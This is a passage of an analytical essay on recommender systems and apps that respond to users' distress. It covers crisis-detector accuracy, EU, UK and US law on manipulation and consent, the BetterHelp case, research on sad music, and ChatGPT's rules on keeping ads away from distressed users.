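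A detector's flags are wrong more often when the condition is rarer. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* reports a survey in which 8.9% of adults said they had had a mental-health crisis in the past year. If each had one crisis that lasted two weeks, about 0.34% of adults would be in crisis at any moment, and about one in nineteen of the same detector's flags would be correct.

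Koko's figures show how easily an operator can overstate its detector's accuracy. Jaroszewski and colleagues report that 90% of the software's crisis flags were correct in a test on more than 10,000 labelled posts, with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%. Together, these figures imply that roughly a fifth of the test posts were about a crisis. In the trial, the system flagged only 5.4% of the people who posted. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same there, about 5.5% of those people were in crisis and only 65% of the flags were correct.

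When Koko asked the flagged users, 65.5% agreed that they were in crisis. The rest said that the app had made a mistake or that they had written about somebody else. The close match with the calculated figure is partly luck, since the calculation treats each user as a single post and ignores the moderators. But it means that false alarms alone could explain nearly all the denials, even if nobody hid a crisis for fear of the police.

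How much false alarms matter depends on the response. If a correct flag brings a benefit $B$ and a false one does harm $C$, the response helps on balance in the first example only when

$$160B>490C,$$

so the benefit has to be about three times the harm. A helpline number under the search results easily meets this condition, because a calm user can ignore it. Replacing the whole feed with gentle films might not. At a vulnerability of 0.56, RankAid's ranking accuracy had already fallen from 0.220 to 0.162, and three-quarters of the flagged users would accept that loss for nothing. Sending the police to someone's home would need far stronger evidence than either.

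An operator can set a higher threshold for more intrusive responses. If a stricter detector catches 30% of the 200 distressed users and wrongly flags one calm user in a thousand, about 60 of its 70 flags will be correct. It will miss the other 140 distressed users, who need a helpline link that doesn't depend on detection. The app can also ask users, as Koko did, and let them say that it has misunderstood.

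### Help that feels like an insult

A helpline prompt can also harm someone whom the system has correctly flagged as distressed. When the number appears after a person searches for ways to end their life, it responds to something they chose to type. If it appears because they deleted a selfie, they may conclude that the app has labelled them as ill, or wonder who else will find out. In the Dutch trial, about 11% of participants gave the fear that people would find out as their main reason for avoiding the helpline. Among reluctant Koko users, 43% did not want anyone to call the police and 20% did not trust professionals. An unexplained prompt could confirm such fears and make people less willing to search for help next time. The auditor can check whether users who get a prompt later stop searching for the subject, and ask some of them why.

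Cheerful content can be unwelcome for a different reason. The UCLA audit of TikTok counted upbeat videos as potentially harmful if they dismissed real distress, while the prompt behind RankAid lists light-hearted comedy as a source of rescue. The same video could fit both descriptions, because a joke may relieve someone after a bad day at work but feel cruel to someone whose child is in hospital. A "not now" button would let people refuse the comedy without explaining themselves, and would give the operator better information than a language model's label.

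A feed that removes gloomy posts may also remove the people its users want to talk to, and this loss of company may be the most serious harm. More than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)*, a trial record, cites a survey of American military personnel in which 48–54% preferred to talk to peers or partners when stressed, compared with 4–7% who preferred medical or mental-health professionals.

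Moving gloomy posts down may also isolate the people who write them. Suppose a woman writes that she can't cope since her brother died. A language model could reasonably score her post as hopeless and risky, and a formula like RankAid would then move it down for every vulnerable reader. Some of those readers are bereaved too, and are among the people most likely to write back. An operator could exempt posts from friends and from groups the user has joined, but some of those groups encourage self-harm, so the exemption would need limits. To test the exemption, the auditor should count the replies distressed people receive as well as the gloomy posts they see.

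## Where do law and regulators draw the line?

An operator that wants to comfort distressed users can rank items with almost the same formula as one that wants to sell to them. The main laws on recommendations in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States forbid only certain ways of responding to a customer's mood. An auditor whose findings may reach a regulator therefore has to know whether a case depends on what the operator intended, what it knew, how its policy changed people's choices, or how much harm followed.

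### Manipulation and vulnerability in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulation, but only when four conditions hold together:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
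3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) instead requires, as its second condition, that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also doesn't require proof that people were less able to make an informed decision. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

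Passing sadness is not on the list in (b). The European Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them, though it adds that exploiting them may breach (a). By the same reasoning, a bad night does not bring the blanket buyer under (b). Her overdraft might, because the Commission accepts that temporary over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation, but the auditor would have to show that the app exploited her debts and not only her mood. Disability covers long-term mental impairments, which could include lasting depression but not one evening of low mood. Age covers everyone under 18. If a system learned to sell beauty products to 13-year-old girls who delete selfies, (b) could apply without proof that the girls were distressed, provided the harm was significant.

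A system that uses proxies can also fall under (b). The Commission's example is an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in low-income postcodes. Broad variables, such as the make of someone's phone, are too loosely tied to poverty to count as proxies.

### Techniques that nobody intended

Despite the word "purposefully" in (a), the European Commission holds that a system can deploy manipulative techniques that no human intended, for instance because its training data contained many examples of them. It says much the same of deceptive techniques, which a system may learn because they improve its performance. If the imaginary app learns to time countdown offers because they sell, and those offers are manipulative, it fits this description even though its operator never set out to sell to unhappy people.

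The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It treats bias under (b) similarly. A system that disadvantages poor people because of skewed training data does not automatically exploit them, but it does if the provider knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it. Reading an auditor's report can therefore change the operator's position, as it can under Ferguson's test for exploitation.

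A court might reject the Commission's reading of "purposefully", which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly. However, Article 5(1)(a) refers to a technique's "effect" as an alternative to its objective, which suggests that lawmakers did not want every case to depend on motive.

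### Hidden advertising and sad songs

Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The European Commission describes it as influence that is open about its aims and leaves people able to weigh the information and choose. For example, a company may analyse customers' emotions to improve its support if the customers know about it. But the Commission considers an advertising system manipulative if it secretly infers emotions to offer products at higher prices when a user is most likely to buy.

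The app's £20 countdown offer resembles the second example in being hidden and well timed, but differs in that everyone pays the same price. It probably still fits the Commission's general description of manipulation as mostly covert techniques that often exploit psychological weaknesses. Under the same description, however, the operator could argue that a visible clock is ordinary advertising, which the Act does not treat as manipulative in itself.

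The Commission also discusses a music platform that infers listeners' moods and plays songs to match, while avoiding too many depressive ones. It considers significant harm unlikely in this case. The condition about depressive songs implies that a platform has to monitor the effects of its mood-matching over time. A provider can breach (a) without intending harm. In another example, a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits pushes vulnerable users into dangerous exercise. The Commission says this would breach (a) if the provider had not taken proper precautions.

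A separate provision, Article 5(1)(f), prohibits AI systems that infer emotions, but only in workplaces and educational institutions. It does not apply to a shop inferring its customers' emotions.

### How much harm is significant?

Most mood-dependent selling would probably escape the AI Act because it would not meet the Act's harm condition. The European Commission's considerations include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. It need not have happened yet, but the technique must have a plausible causal link to the changed behaviour, and that behaviour must have one to the harm.

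Suppose the app causes 20 marginal purchases per 1,000 distressed sessions, each of which leaves the buyer £8 worse off by her considered preference. Over 10 million such sessions, users lose

$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{20}{1{,}000}\times £8=£1.6\text{ million}.$$

The number of people affected counts towards significance, but the Commission also says individual effects should always be material and significant. An £8 loss is neither for most people. The case would be stronger if the auditor found a smaller group who bought something on every bad night and ended up in serious debt.

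### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms examine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) focuses more on "systemic" risks than on proof that a platform injured a particular person. Very large platforms must identify and reduce these risks, which include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to these risks. A platform could therefore breach the Act by never examining whether its recommender responds to distress, even if nobody had proved that it does.

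Article 25 prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and Article 26 prohibits them from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health information. Sadness is not listed as sensitive data, but an inference that somebody has depression could count as health data. Article 28 prohibits profiling-based advertisements to minors. Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. That version may be close to mood-blind, so an auditor could use it as the comparison in a randomised trial.

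Independent auditors must check very large platforms every year. According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, the auditors who wrote the first reports, published in late 2024, followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. They inspect documents, watch staff carry out procedures, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These checks suit accounting systems, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow, but a recommender changes as it learns. Its settings may be in order on the day of the audit, but its effect on distressed users may be quite different a month later.

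The platform's own explanations can also mislead auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites research on accounts that had never commented on TikTok. For 34% of the videos these accounts received, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who accepted a similar label as the reason a distressed user saw a countdown offer would only be confirming the platform's own account.

The paper proposes adding simulated users to audits, which could test how the recommender behaves rather than whether the paperwork exists. This would improve on current audits, although it would not measure anyone's welfare. The paper also notes that the rules set no fixed standard of proof. Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and the European Commission judges each case. A stricter standard would make reports easier to compare, but it could tie auditors to methods that do not suit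 every platform.

Outside researchers may get better evidence through Article 40, which lets vetted researchers ask very large platforms for internal data to study systemic risks. To study mood, they should ask for the logged data that off-policy estimation needs, including the system's probability of showing each item.

### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The DSA does not cover a shop that sells only its own goods, since such a shop is not an online platform, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does. The directive prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission points out that the directive has no threshold of significant harm and that nobody has to prove the practice changed a decision. The sale of the blanket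 could therefore be a consumer-law case even though the buyer's £8 loss is too small for the AI Act.

When a practice mainly affects a vulnerable group, the test concerns that group's average member. Courts judge that person's typical reaction rather than applying a statistical test, so no fixed percentage of people has to respond. In a 2024 case called *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice also accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. In the app's experiment, countdown offers produced an extra purchase in only 2 of every 100 distressed sessions, and most distressed users bought nothing under either policy. The operator might therefore argue that the average distressed user was unaffected. The experiment would be useful evidence on that question but would not settle it by itself.

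The current Directive recognises groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, a list that doesn't easily cover grief. Its rules on aggressive selling mention exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement, but only if the trader knows about it.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would move the language about misfortune into the general test of vulnerability. Vulnerability could then result from "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the trader would only have to be reasonably able to foresee the vulnerability. A bereavement would probably qualify,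 but an ordinary low mood might not be grave enough.

The proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a decision protected by consumer law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome both points as clarifications of existing law. The second matters for an operator that earns money from viewing time, because keeping a distressed user watching could be unfair even if she never buys anything.

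Article 10 of the proposal would extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that fake claims that a product is about to run out would be unlawful, whatever the customer's mood. A genuine countdown is harder to classify. The operator would say the interface is honest, while a regulator could answer that using hidden signs of distress to choose when to show the countdown is part of operating the interface.

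The proposal is weakest on personalised advertising that exploits people's emotional state, the practice most relevant here. Before publication, the European Commission was concerned about personalised advertising that used information about consumers' "emotional or financial distress", according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog finds no such ban in Article 12, which covers only profiling of minors and profiling with sensitive data. An advertisement timed to follow a deleted selfie would therefore be prohibited only if it breached one of the more general rules.

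Article 13 covers vulnerable adults, but only for prices. It would prohibit personalised pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, since otherwise every shop would have a reason to monitor its customers' moods. The rule also favours an operator whose system raises prices after a customer deletes a photo but does not label the customer as distressed, because the operator can say it was not reasonably certain that the customer was vulnerable.

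The proposal would let people turn off features such as autoplay. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that some members of the European Parliament want addictive features off by default, and that one called the proposed opt-out a "historic mistake". An opt-out can work as an advance instruction if someone sets it on a good day to protect herself on a bad one, but someone who first needs it at midnight is less likely to search the settings for it.

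As of early December 2026, the proposal still had to pass through the EU's legislative procedure, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Parliament and the member states could restore the missing ban or weaken the remaining provisions.

### A problem gambler's consent

English courts have considered whether someone with impaired judgement can consent to the use of their data, which is a closely related question. In one case, the claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices or browser, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. After overcoming his problem, he sued for compensation, arguing that the company had acted unlawfully and that this made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

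In 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate actions indicating consent, but held that the consent also had to be of good enough quality. The company could prove this by showing what was actually in his mind or, failing that, that his choice was fully autonomous. It also had to meet minimum standards of evidence. She found that he lacked subjective consent and that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy, so his consent was not freely given. She therefore held that all of the company's disputed activities had been unlawful.

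The Court of Appeal overturned the decision on 21 April 2026. In the lead judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Warby (2026) held that the test of consent is objective. The company must show that the person did something to signify agreement, typically ticking a box, and that it was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts should judge each of these from the context, including what the two sides told each other and the structure of their relationship, and should not examine whether the person was vulnerable or what they were thinking.

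The company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had suggested a compromise in which vulnerability might matter if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby also rejected this. The question is whether the customer consented, and in his view the company's state of mind cannot determine that.

The practical argument for the ruling is that a website cannot know each visitor's state of mind. If consent depended on it, a company could follow the rules carefully and still find out years later that it had acted unlawfully. The argument against the ruling is that it lets a company rely on a ticked consent box from someone whom its own data flag as unable to stop. Both arguments are reasonable, and they suggest addressing the company's knowledge outside the definition of consent.

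The Court of Appeal also found the trial unfair to the company, because RTM had not put forward the reasoning on which the judge decided the case. According to the court's summary of its decision, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the judge should have found that RTM did consent to direct marketing. She was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to personalise the marketing, and she was wrong to treat its profiling as necessarily unlawful. The court set aside the ruling on liability but did not declare everything the company had done lawful. It concluded that the case had to go back to the High Court and invited both sides to argue which issues should be sent back.

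Even when a customer has given valid consent, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process his data fairly and transparently as well as lawfully. What an operator knew about the customer is more naturally a question of fairness than of consent. If a betting company's data show that a customer chases his losses late at night, and the company sends him a bonus at that moment, he may have a case that this use of his data was unfair even if he agreed to marketing. A court would still need to accept that argument.

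Even an objective test can invalidate some consent. Warby discusses an earlier case in which subscribers to a newsletter about Brexit had agreed to receive information that might interest them, and then received insurance marketing. A tribunal held that their consent was neither specific nor informed. A shopping app that asks permission to "personalise your experience" and then uses deleted photos to time its offers could fail to obtain valid consent for the same reason, whatever its customers' state of mind. The case also shows why a ticked box gives an auditor poor evidence that a policy serves anyone. Consent may be legally valid even if the customer could hardly have refused.

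### Unfairness and the social-media trials in the United States

The FTC can act against unfair practices under federal law. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended harm. Its refund cases against Amazon and Epic Games dealt with unwanted purchases.

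This test treats small losses differently than the AI Act does. The FTC said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the £1.6 million that the app's users lost, £8 at a time, might qualify. Emotional distress alone ordinarily would not qualify, so an American case would rest more on the financial loss than on users' moods. The operator could reply that customers can avoid the loss by ignoring the offer. An auditor could answer with evidence that customers did not know what had triggered the offer and that buyers regretted most of the marginal purchases.

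The social-media trials that began in 2026 concern platform design in general, not just emotional targeting. In the first to reach a jury in Los Angeles, a young woman claimed that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health through features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Claims like hers focus on design partly because federal law shields platforms from most liability for what users post. To decide negligence, the jury had to consider whether the companies took reasonable care and whether any failure to do so was a substantial factor in her injuries. It did not have to decide whether a recommender treated her differently when she felt low, so such a trial can establish that a design harms people without showing that it exploits a passing mood.

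### What an auditor would have to prove

None of these rules requires intent, although evidence of it would help almost any case. The rules differ much more in how they treat knowledge and harm.

| Rule | Effect on choice | What the operator knew | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Appreciably impaired decision, actual or likely | Whether it could foresee the harm | Significant, actual or likely |
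| AI Act, vulnerability | Materially distorted behaviour, actual or likely | Whether it could foresee the harm | Significant, actual or likely |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risk | No individual decision needed | What its risk assessment should have found | A systemic risk, such as serious effects on wellbeing |
| EU consumer law, general test | Likely to change a purchase decision | Whether it could foresee a group's vulnerability | No threshold |
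| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, pricing | No separate test | Reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable | Reasonably likely |
| Data protection, validity of consent | Whether the person freely signified agreement | Irrelevant in England after *RTM* | None needed, except to claim compensation |
| US unfairness | Whether people could reasonably avoid the injury | No separate test | Substantial, and not outweighed by benefits |

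The randomised comparison of mood-dependent and mood-blind versions is useful under most of these rules because it shows what people would have done otherwise. Its 20 extra purchases are direct evidence for a consumer-law case. For the AI Act, the auditor would also need to show that the offer impaired the decision, and how, and that the resulting sales caused significant harm. One way to show the impairment is to test whether the extra sales disappear when the app removes the clock. A case about consent would need only the wording on the screen and a record of what the customer clicked.

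An experiment run afterwards cannot show what the operator knew, so the auditor should ask for dated test results, complaints and internal messages, and find out who received them. If the operator learned in March that countdown offers cluster after users delete photos and was still showing them in September, the operator will find it much harder to claim that the pattern was incidental or that it had taken proper precautions.

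## Which cases remain disputed?

Sensible people would still disagree about some cases even with proof of what an operator knew and what its policy did to people. The right experiment would settle some of these disputes, but in others the two sides could accept the same results and still reach different verdicts.

### A comforting purchase that the buyer doesn't regret

On the evening his dog dies, a man opens the imaginary shopping app. It infers from his searches that he is sad and shows him a £9 tin of hot chocolate at its normal price, with no countdown timer. He buys it, though he wouldn't have on an ordinary day. He drinks it most evenings for a fortnight, and a month later he says he would buy it again.

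He is better off judged by his choice, his considered preference and how he felt, and £9 is too little to matter much on an objective list of what makes a life go well. The retail-therapy experiments also suggest that choosing something may have given him back a little control. A defender of the app can fairly ask what grounds he has for complaint.

A critic would answer that the app's operator made money from his grief without telling him. A florist learns that a customer is bereaved when the customer asks for a wreath, whereas the app inferred it from searches he had made for another reason. He may be content only because he doesn't know this. The critic could add that one happy customer is weak evidence about a policy that shows comforting products to thousands of sad people, some of whom buy something on every bad night.

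An auditor can check both points. The regret survey shows how many of the marginal buyers resemble him, and the auditor can tell some of the contented buyers why the tin appeared. If most of those buyers then feel used, the complaint about hidden influence still holds, even though they liked the chocolate.

Suppose instead that almost none of the grieving buyers mind. The remaining dispute is about values: whether it is wrong to profit from a person's grief when that person benefits from the sale and doesn't mind. Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable suggests that it is, while Arneson would compare the operator to a sandwich seller who profits from hunger. Arneson's position is stronger here, because it is hard to name anyone whom a ban on such sales would help.

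### Sad songs for sad listeners

A streaming service that plays mournful songs to a miserable listener may be comforting her or prolonging her misery. People also choose such songs for themselves, and according to the systematic review *The pleasures of sad music*, they report listening to sad music more often when they are alone, lonely or in distress.

Many people say that listening to sad music helps when they are sad. *Extreme Metal Music and Anger Processing* cites a study of 65 adults from five countries in which sad music helped people experience their sadness fully and then feel better. Other listeners want comfort without a change of mood. In *Music Use for Mood Regulation*, six of seven young people with tendencies to depression described choosing music that matched their mood, often to make the feeling more bearable. One said, "I'm tired and I'm still sad but it's less heavy."

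Cheerful music is not clearly an improvement for sad listeners. *The role of active music making in fostering resilience* notes that people made sad in experiments tend to judge happy music inappropriate or useless for lifting their mood.

The evidence against sad music mostly concerns people who ruminate, or go over the same painful thoughts repeatedly. The review of metal music cites three studies in which listeners' mood became more depressed, and suggests rumination as a possible reason. People who habitually ruminate also tend to enjoy sad music more, so their enjoyment is poor evidence that it is good for them. *Group Rumination* (Garrido, Eerola and McFerran, 2017) surveyed people recruited through online depression groups and mental-health websites, and found that those with depression were more likely to ruminate over music together. The survey can't show whether the music deepened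 their depression or their depression drew them to the music.

*Sad as a Matter of Evidence* offers another explanation for the attraction: sad material confirms how people with depression already see themselves. If so, a listener could sincerely prefer the mournful playlist because of the illness it feeds. But the evidence for this is indirect, and the same preference could come from wanting to feel understood.

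Most of this research relies on people's own accounts of their listening. A small laboratory study, *Neural response to sad autobiographical recall and sad music listening post recall*, measured mood at several points. Fifteen people felt about as bad while listening to sad music as they had while recalling a sad memory just before, yet they described the listening experience as positive. Their ratings don't show whether the sadness would have lifted sooner in silence.

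The main dispute is therefore factual, and a streaming service could largely settle it with an experiment. Whenever its recommender was about to play sad songs to a consenting listener, the service would play them half the time, at random, and otherwise play calm music that is neither sad nor cheerful. It would ask listeners to rate their mood an hour later and again the next morning. It would also have to analyze ruminators' results separately, since a small average improvement in mood could hide harm to them.

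A smaller disagreement about values would remain over the listener who feels less alone but no happier. A mood scale would show no benefit to her. She can judge better than the auditor whether feeling less alone matters, at least if she doesn't feel worse the next day.

### Therapy advertisements and the BetterHelp case

Distressed people are the natural audience for therapy, and an advertisement may reach someone who would never have looked for a therapist, but it may do so when she is too upset to judge whether she can afford one. BetterHelp, an American online counselling company, charged $60 to $90 a week, or about $3,100 to $4,700 a year, when the FTC brought a case against it.

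New customers filled in a questionnaire that covered, among other things, whether they were "experiencing overwhelming sadness, grief, or depression". BetterHelp assured them that their answers would stay private. The FTC's complaint, reproduced in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, alleges that the company then did the following:

1. In 2017 and 2018 it uploaded the email addresses of more than 7 million customers and visitors to Facebook. It scrambled the addresses first, but knew that Facebook could still match them to its own users.
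2. Facebook matched more than 4 million of them, and so learned that these people had sought therapy.
3. From 2018 to 2020 BetterHelp also told Facebook which people had been in therapy before, and had it find similar people and show them advertisements.
4. Tens of thousands of new customers signed up as a result, bringing in millions of dollars.

In March 2023 the FTC announced a settlement requiring BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds to customers. The order became final that July, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to order banning BetterHelp from sharing health* (2023). BetterHelp neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

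The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists eight counts, which concern missing consent, poor safeguards, broken promises of privacy, and a seal that falsely implied an outside check under the health-privacy law HIPAA. None treats advertising therapy to distressed people as unfair in itself, although an FTC official said that people who seek such help do so "in a moment of vulnerability". The case therefore leaves the dispute about such advertising open.

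The dispute largely depends on whether people who sign up because of an advertisement recover better than they would have without it, counting any care they would have found elsewhere. BetterHelp added about 641,000 American customers in 2020, four times as many as in 2019, but this growth doesn't show that they recovered better, because people can sign up for therapy that doesn't help them. An auditor could run a trial among people who click on the advertisement, sending half to the company's usual sign-up page and half to a page that also lists free and cheaper care. After three months, the auditor would compare the two groups' symptoms and spending.

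The same trial would suit a meditation app. Its advertisements might do worse, because a paid recording of breathing instructions has close free substitutes, such as the exercise that the imaginary app kept from its customer.

The argument about data concerns values, so good results would not settle it. Most of the people whose addresses BetterHelp uploaded did not gain from the advertisements. Even if every new customer had recovered completely, someone who had filled in the questionnaire in 2017 could still object that Facebook now knew she had sought therapy.

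### Videos about living with depression

A woman posts a short video every week about her depression. In one she films nine days of dirty dishes. One viewer recognises her own kitchen, feels less ashamed and rings her doctor. Another had been getting better, but after watching thirty such videos he thinks about little else. A third begins to wonder whether she is ill enough to deserve help, since her kitchen is clean.

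The argument for recommending these videos is that they provide company that a helpline number can't, and that hiding them would isolate the woman who makes them. The argument against is that the recommender controls who sees the next thirty. The viewer who was getting better lingered on a few, and his feed filled with more, as feeds did in the UCLA audit of TikTok. A "recovery" label also doesn't reliably show that a video is safe to recommend.

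The cause of the harm matters most. If the harm comes from the number of such videos a person watches, the operator can limit them to one or two an evening, which would settle most of the dispute. If it comes from details such as a person's lowest weight or a method of self-harm, the operator can restrict only the videos that contain them. An auditor could test the first possibility by randomly varying how many of these videos consenting viewers receive.

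Cases are difficult to settle when the same videos comfort one viewer and harm another. Suppose that for every 1,000 viewers, 300 feel a little less alone and 5 relapse, and nobody can predict which 5. People who agreed on those numbers could still disagree about whether to recommend the videos, because no experiment can show how much slight comfort makes up for a relapse. Letting viewers choose helps only partly, since those who relapse may have chosen the videos too.

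An audit for exploitation should also cover the woman who makes the videos. If the platform pays her by the view and the videos from her worst weeks attract the largest audience, she has a reason to keep filming when she feels worst, and the platform earns money from that. All her viewers might benefit even though she doesn't.

### Keeping advertisements away from distressed users

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rules them out in conversations that involve significant mental distress, unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, or a real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability. Its examples include grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship. A passing mention of such a subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads.

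The argument for this policy is that nobody has to judge whether an offer would comfort or exploit a grieving user if she never sees one, and that OpenAI gives up the revenue. But some users will miss an offer they needed. OpenAI accepts advertisements from licensed lawyers in the United States but shows no advertisements in cases of "urgent legal jeopardy", so the people who most need a lawyer won't see one advertised. ChatGPT can still tell them in its answer how to find free legal advice, which may serve them better.

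The stronger objection is that OpenAI has to detect distress to withhold anything, and its changes to the rule have made this harder. In February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company stopped automatically excluding conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* reports that by November an agency was placing hospitals' advertisements in ChatGPT. The agency wants them to appear beside general questions, such as a request to understand heart health. OpenAI told AdExchanger that it shows no advertisements if a user's own condition is even "strongly implied".

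Software can enforce a rule against advertisements in all health conversations by recognising only the topic. Under the present rule, it must also judge whether somebody who asks about heart disease is curious or frightened. A narrower exclusion earns more money and lets more useful offers through, but the software must inspect the user more closely. OpenAI also has a financial reason to keep narrowing the exclusion. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the arrival of advertising to internal projections, obtained by The Information, that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of the year.

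The rule also applies to conversations, not to people. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and saved memories can influence which advertisements a user sees if she has personalisation turned on. A woman might discuss her brother's death in the morning and see an advertisement below a recipe in the afternoon. Neither document makes clear whether the morning's conversation could have influenced the choice of that advertisement, so an auditor should check.

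Two facts would do much to settle the dispute. One is how often the filter misses distressed people, for which the policy gives no figures. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have. The tests covered its replies to teenagers, not its advertising, but the testers also found that accounts registered to adults did not switch to the under-18 version even when the user claimed to be 13. Since OpenAI withholds advertisements only from accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, a child using such an account might see them.

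The auditor also needs to know what happens to the judgement that somebody is distressed. If OpenAI uses it once to block an advertisement and then deletes it, the loss of privacy is small, because ChatGPT already has to process the conversation to answer it. By contrast, a shop that had never examined its customers' moods would have to start doing so, and false alarms would wrongly label many calm customers as distressed.

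The rest of the dispute is about how much privacy to give up for protection, which is a question of values. Users can partly avoid this trade-off. ChatGPT shows no advertisements in temporary chats, and people on the free plan can turn them off in return for fewer messages and no image generation. Neither option requires detecting distress, but someone who relies on ChatGPT during bad nights may put up with the advertisements because she needs the messages.

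### A calming feed that keeps people watching

Suppose a video app shows distressed users quiet videos of rivers and pottery. The users feel better and watch for longer, so the operator earns more. Defenders would say that this is how a good business works, just as a baker profits by making bread that people like. Critics would say that the operator cares about viewing time and will switch to worse videos as soon as those keep people watching for longer.

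Care and profit can also diverge within a single evening. Let a user's welfare after $t$ minutes, compared with not opening the app, be

$$W(t)=0.6t-0.01t^2,$$

so that each minute soothes her a little less and costs her a little more sleep. Her welfare is 8 after 20 minutes, peaks at 9 after 30, and falls back to 8 after 40. If the operator earns a penny a minute, keeping her for 40 minutes instead of 20 doubles its income and leaves her exactly as well off. If a mood-blind feed would have given her a welfare of 5, the 40-minute version still looks good for both sides, and the auditor could easily miss that its last ten minutes made her worse off.

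To find out which goal the operator puts first, the auditor needs to test a change that helps one and hurts the other. For example, the app could turn off autoplay at 12:30 a.m. for a random half of its users. Suppose those users sleep better and watch ten minutes less. If the operator adopts the change, it has shown that it will give up some viewing time for its users' welfare. If it discards the change and keeps describing the feed as care, the critics are right about its priorities, though some users may still be better off with the feed than without it.

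The same check applies to OpenAI's claim about its advertising, "We don't optimize for time spent". An auditor would look for product changes that lengthened conversations without helping users, and see whether the company rejected them.

Most of this dispute is therefore about facts. It becomes a dispute about values only if the two goals always lead to the same recommendations in practice and someone still objects that the operator helps people for the wrong reason. That objection may be a fair criticism of the operator's character, but it gives the user no reason to want a different feed.

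### Changing one feature at a time

The hot-chocolate sale is a useful first test of the accounts of exploitation because they conflict over it. In the table, each version after the first changes one feature of the original sale, and "yes" means the version is objectionable under that account.

| Version of the sale | Unfair price (Wertheimer) | Duty to protect (Goodin) | Duty of loyalty (Richards and Hartzog) | Use of vulnerability (Wood) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) |
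|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: £9, reason hidden | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The app gives the reason | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| He asked for such offers on a good day | No | Probably not | No | Weakly | No |
| £14 for sad customers, £9 for others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He can cancel with one tap until morning | No | Less strongly | No | Less strongly | Yes |
| The operator earns nothing | No | No | No | No | Yes |

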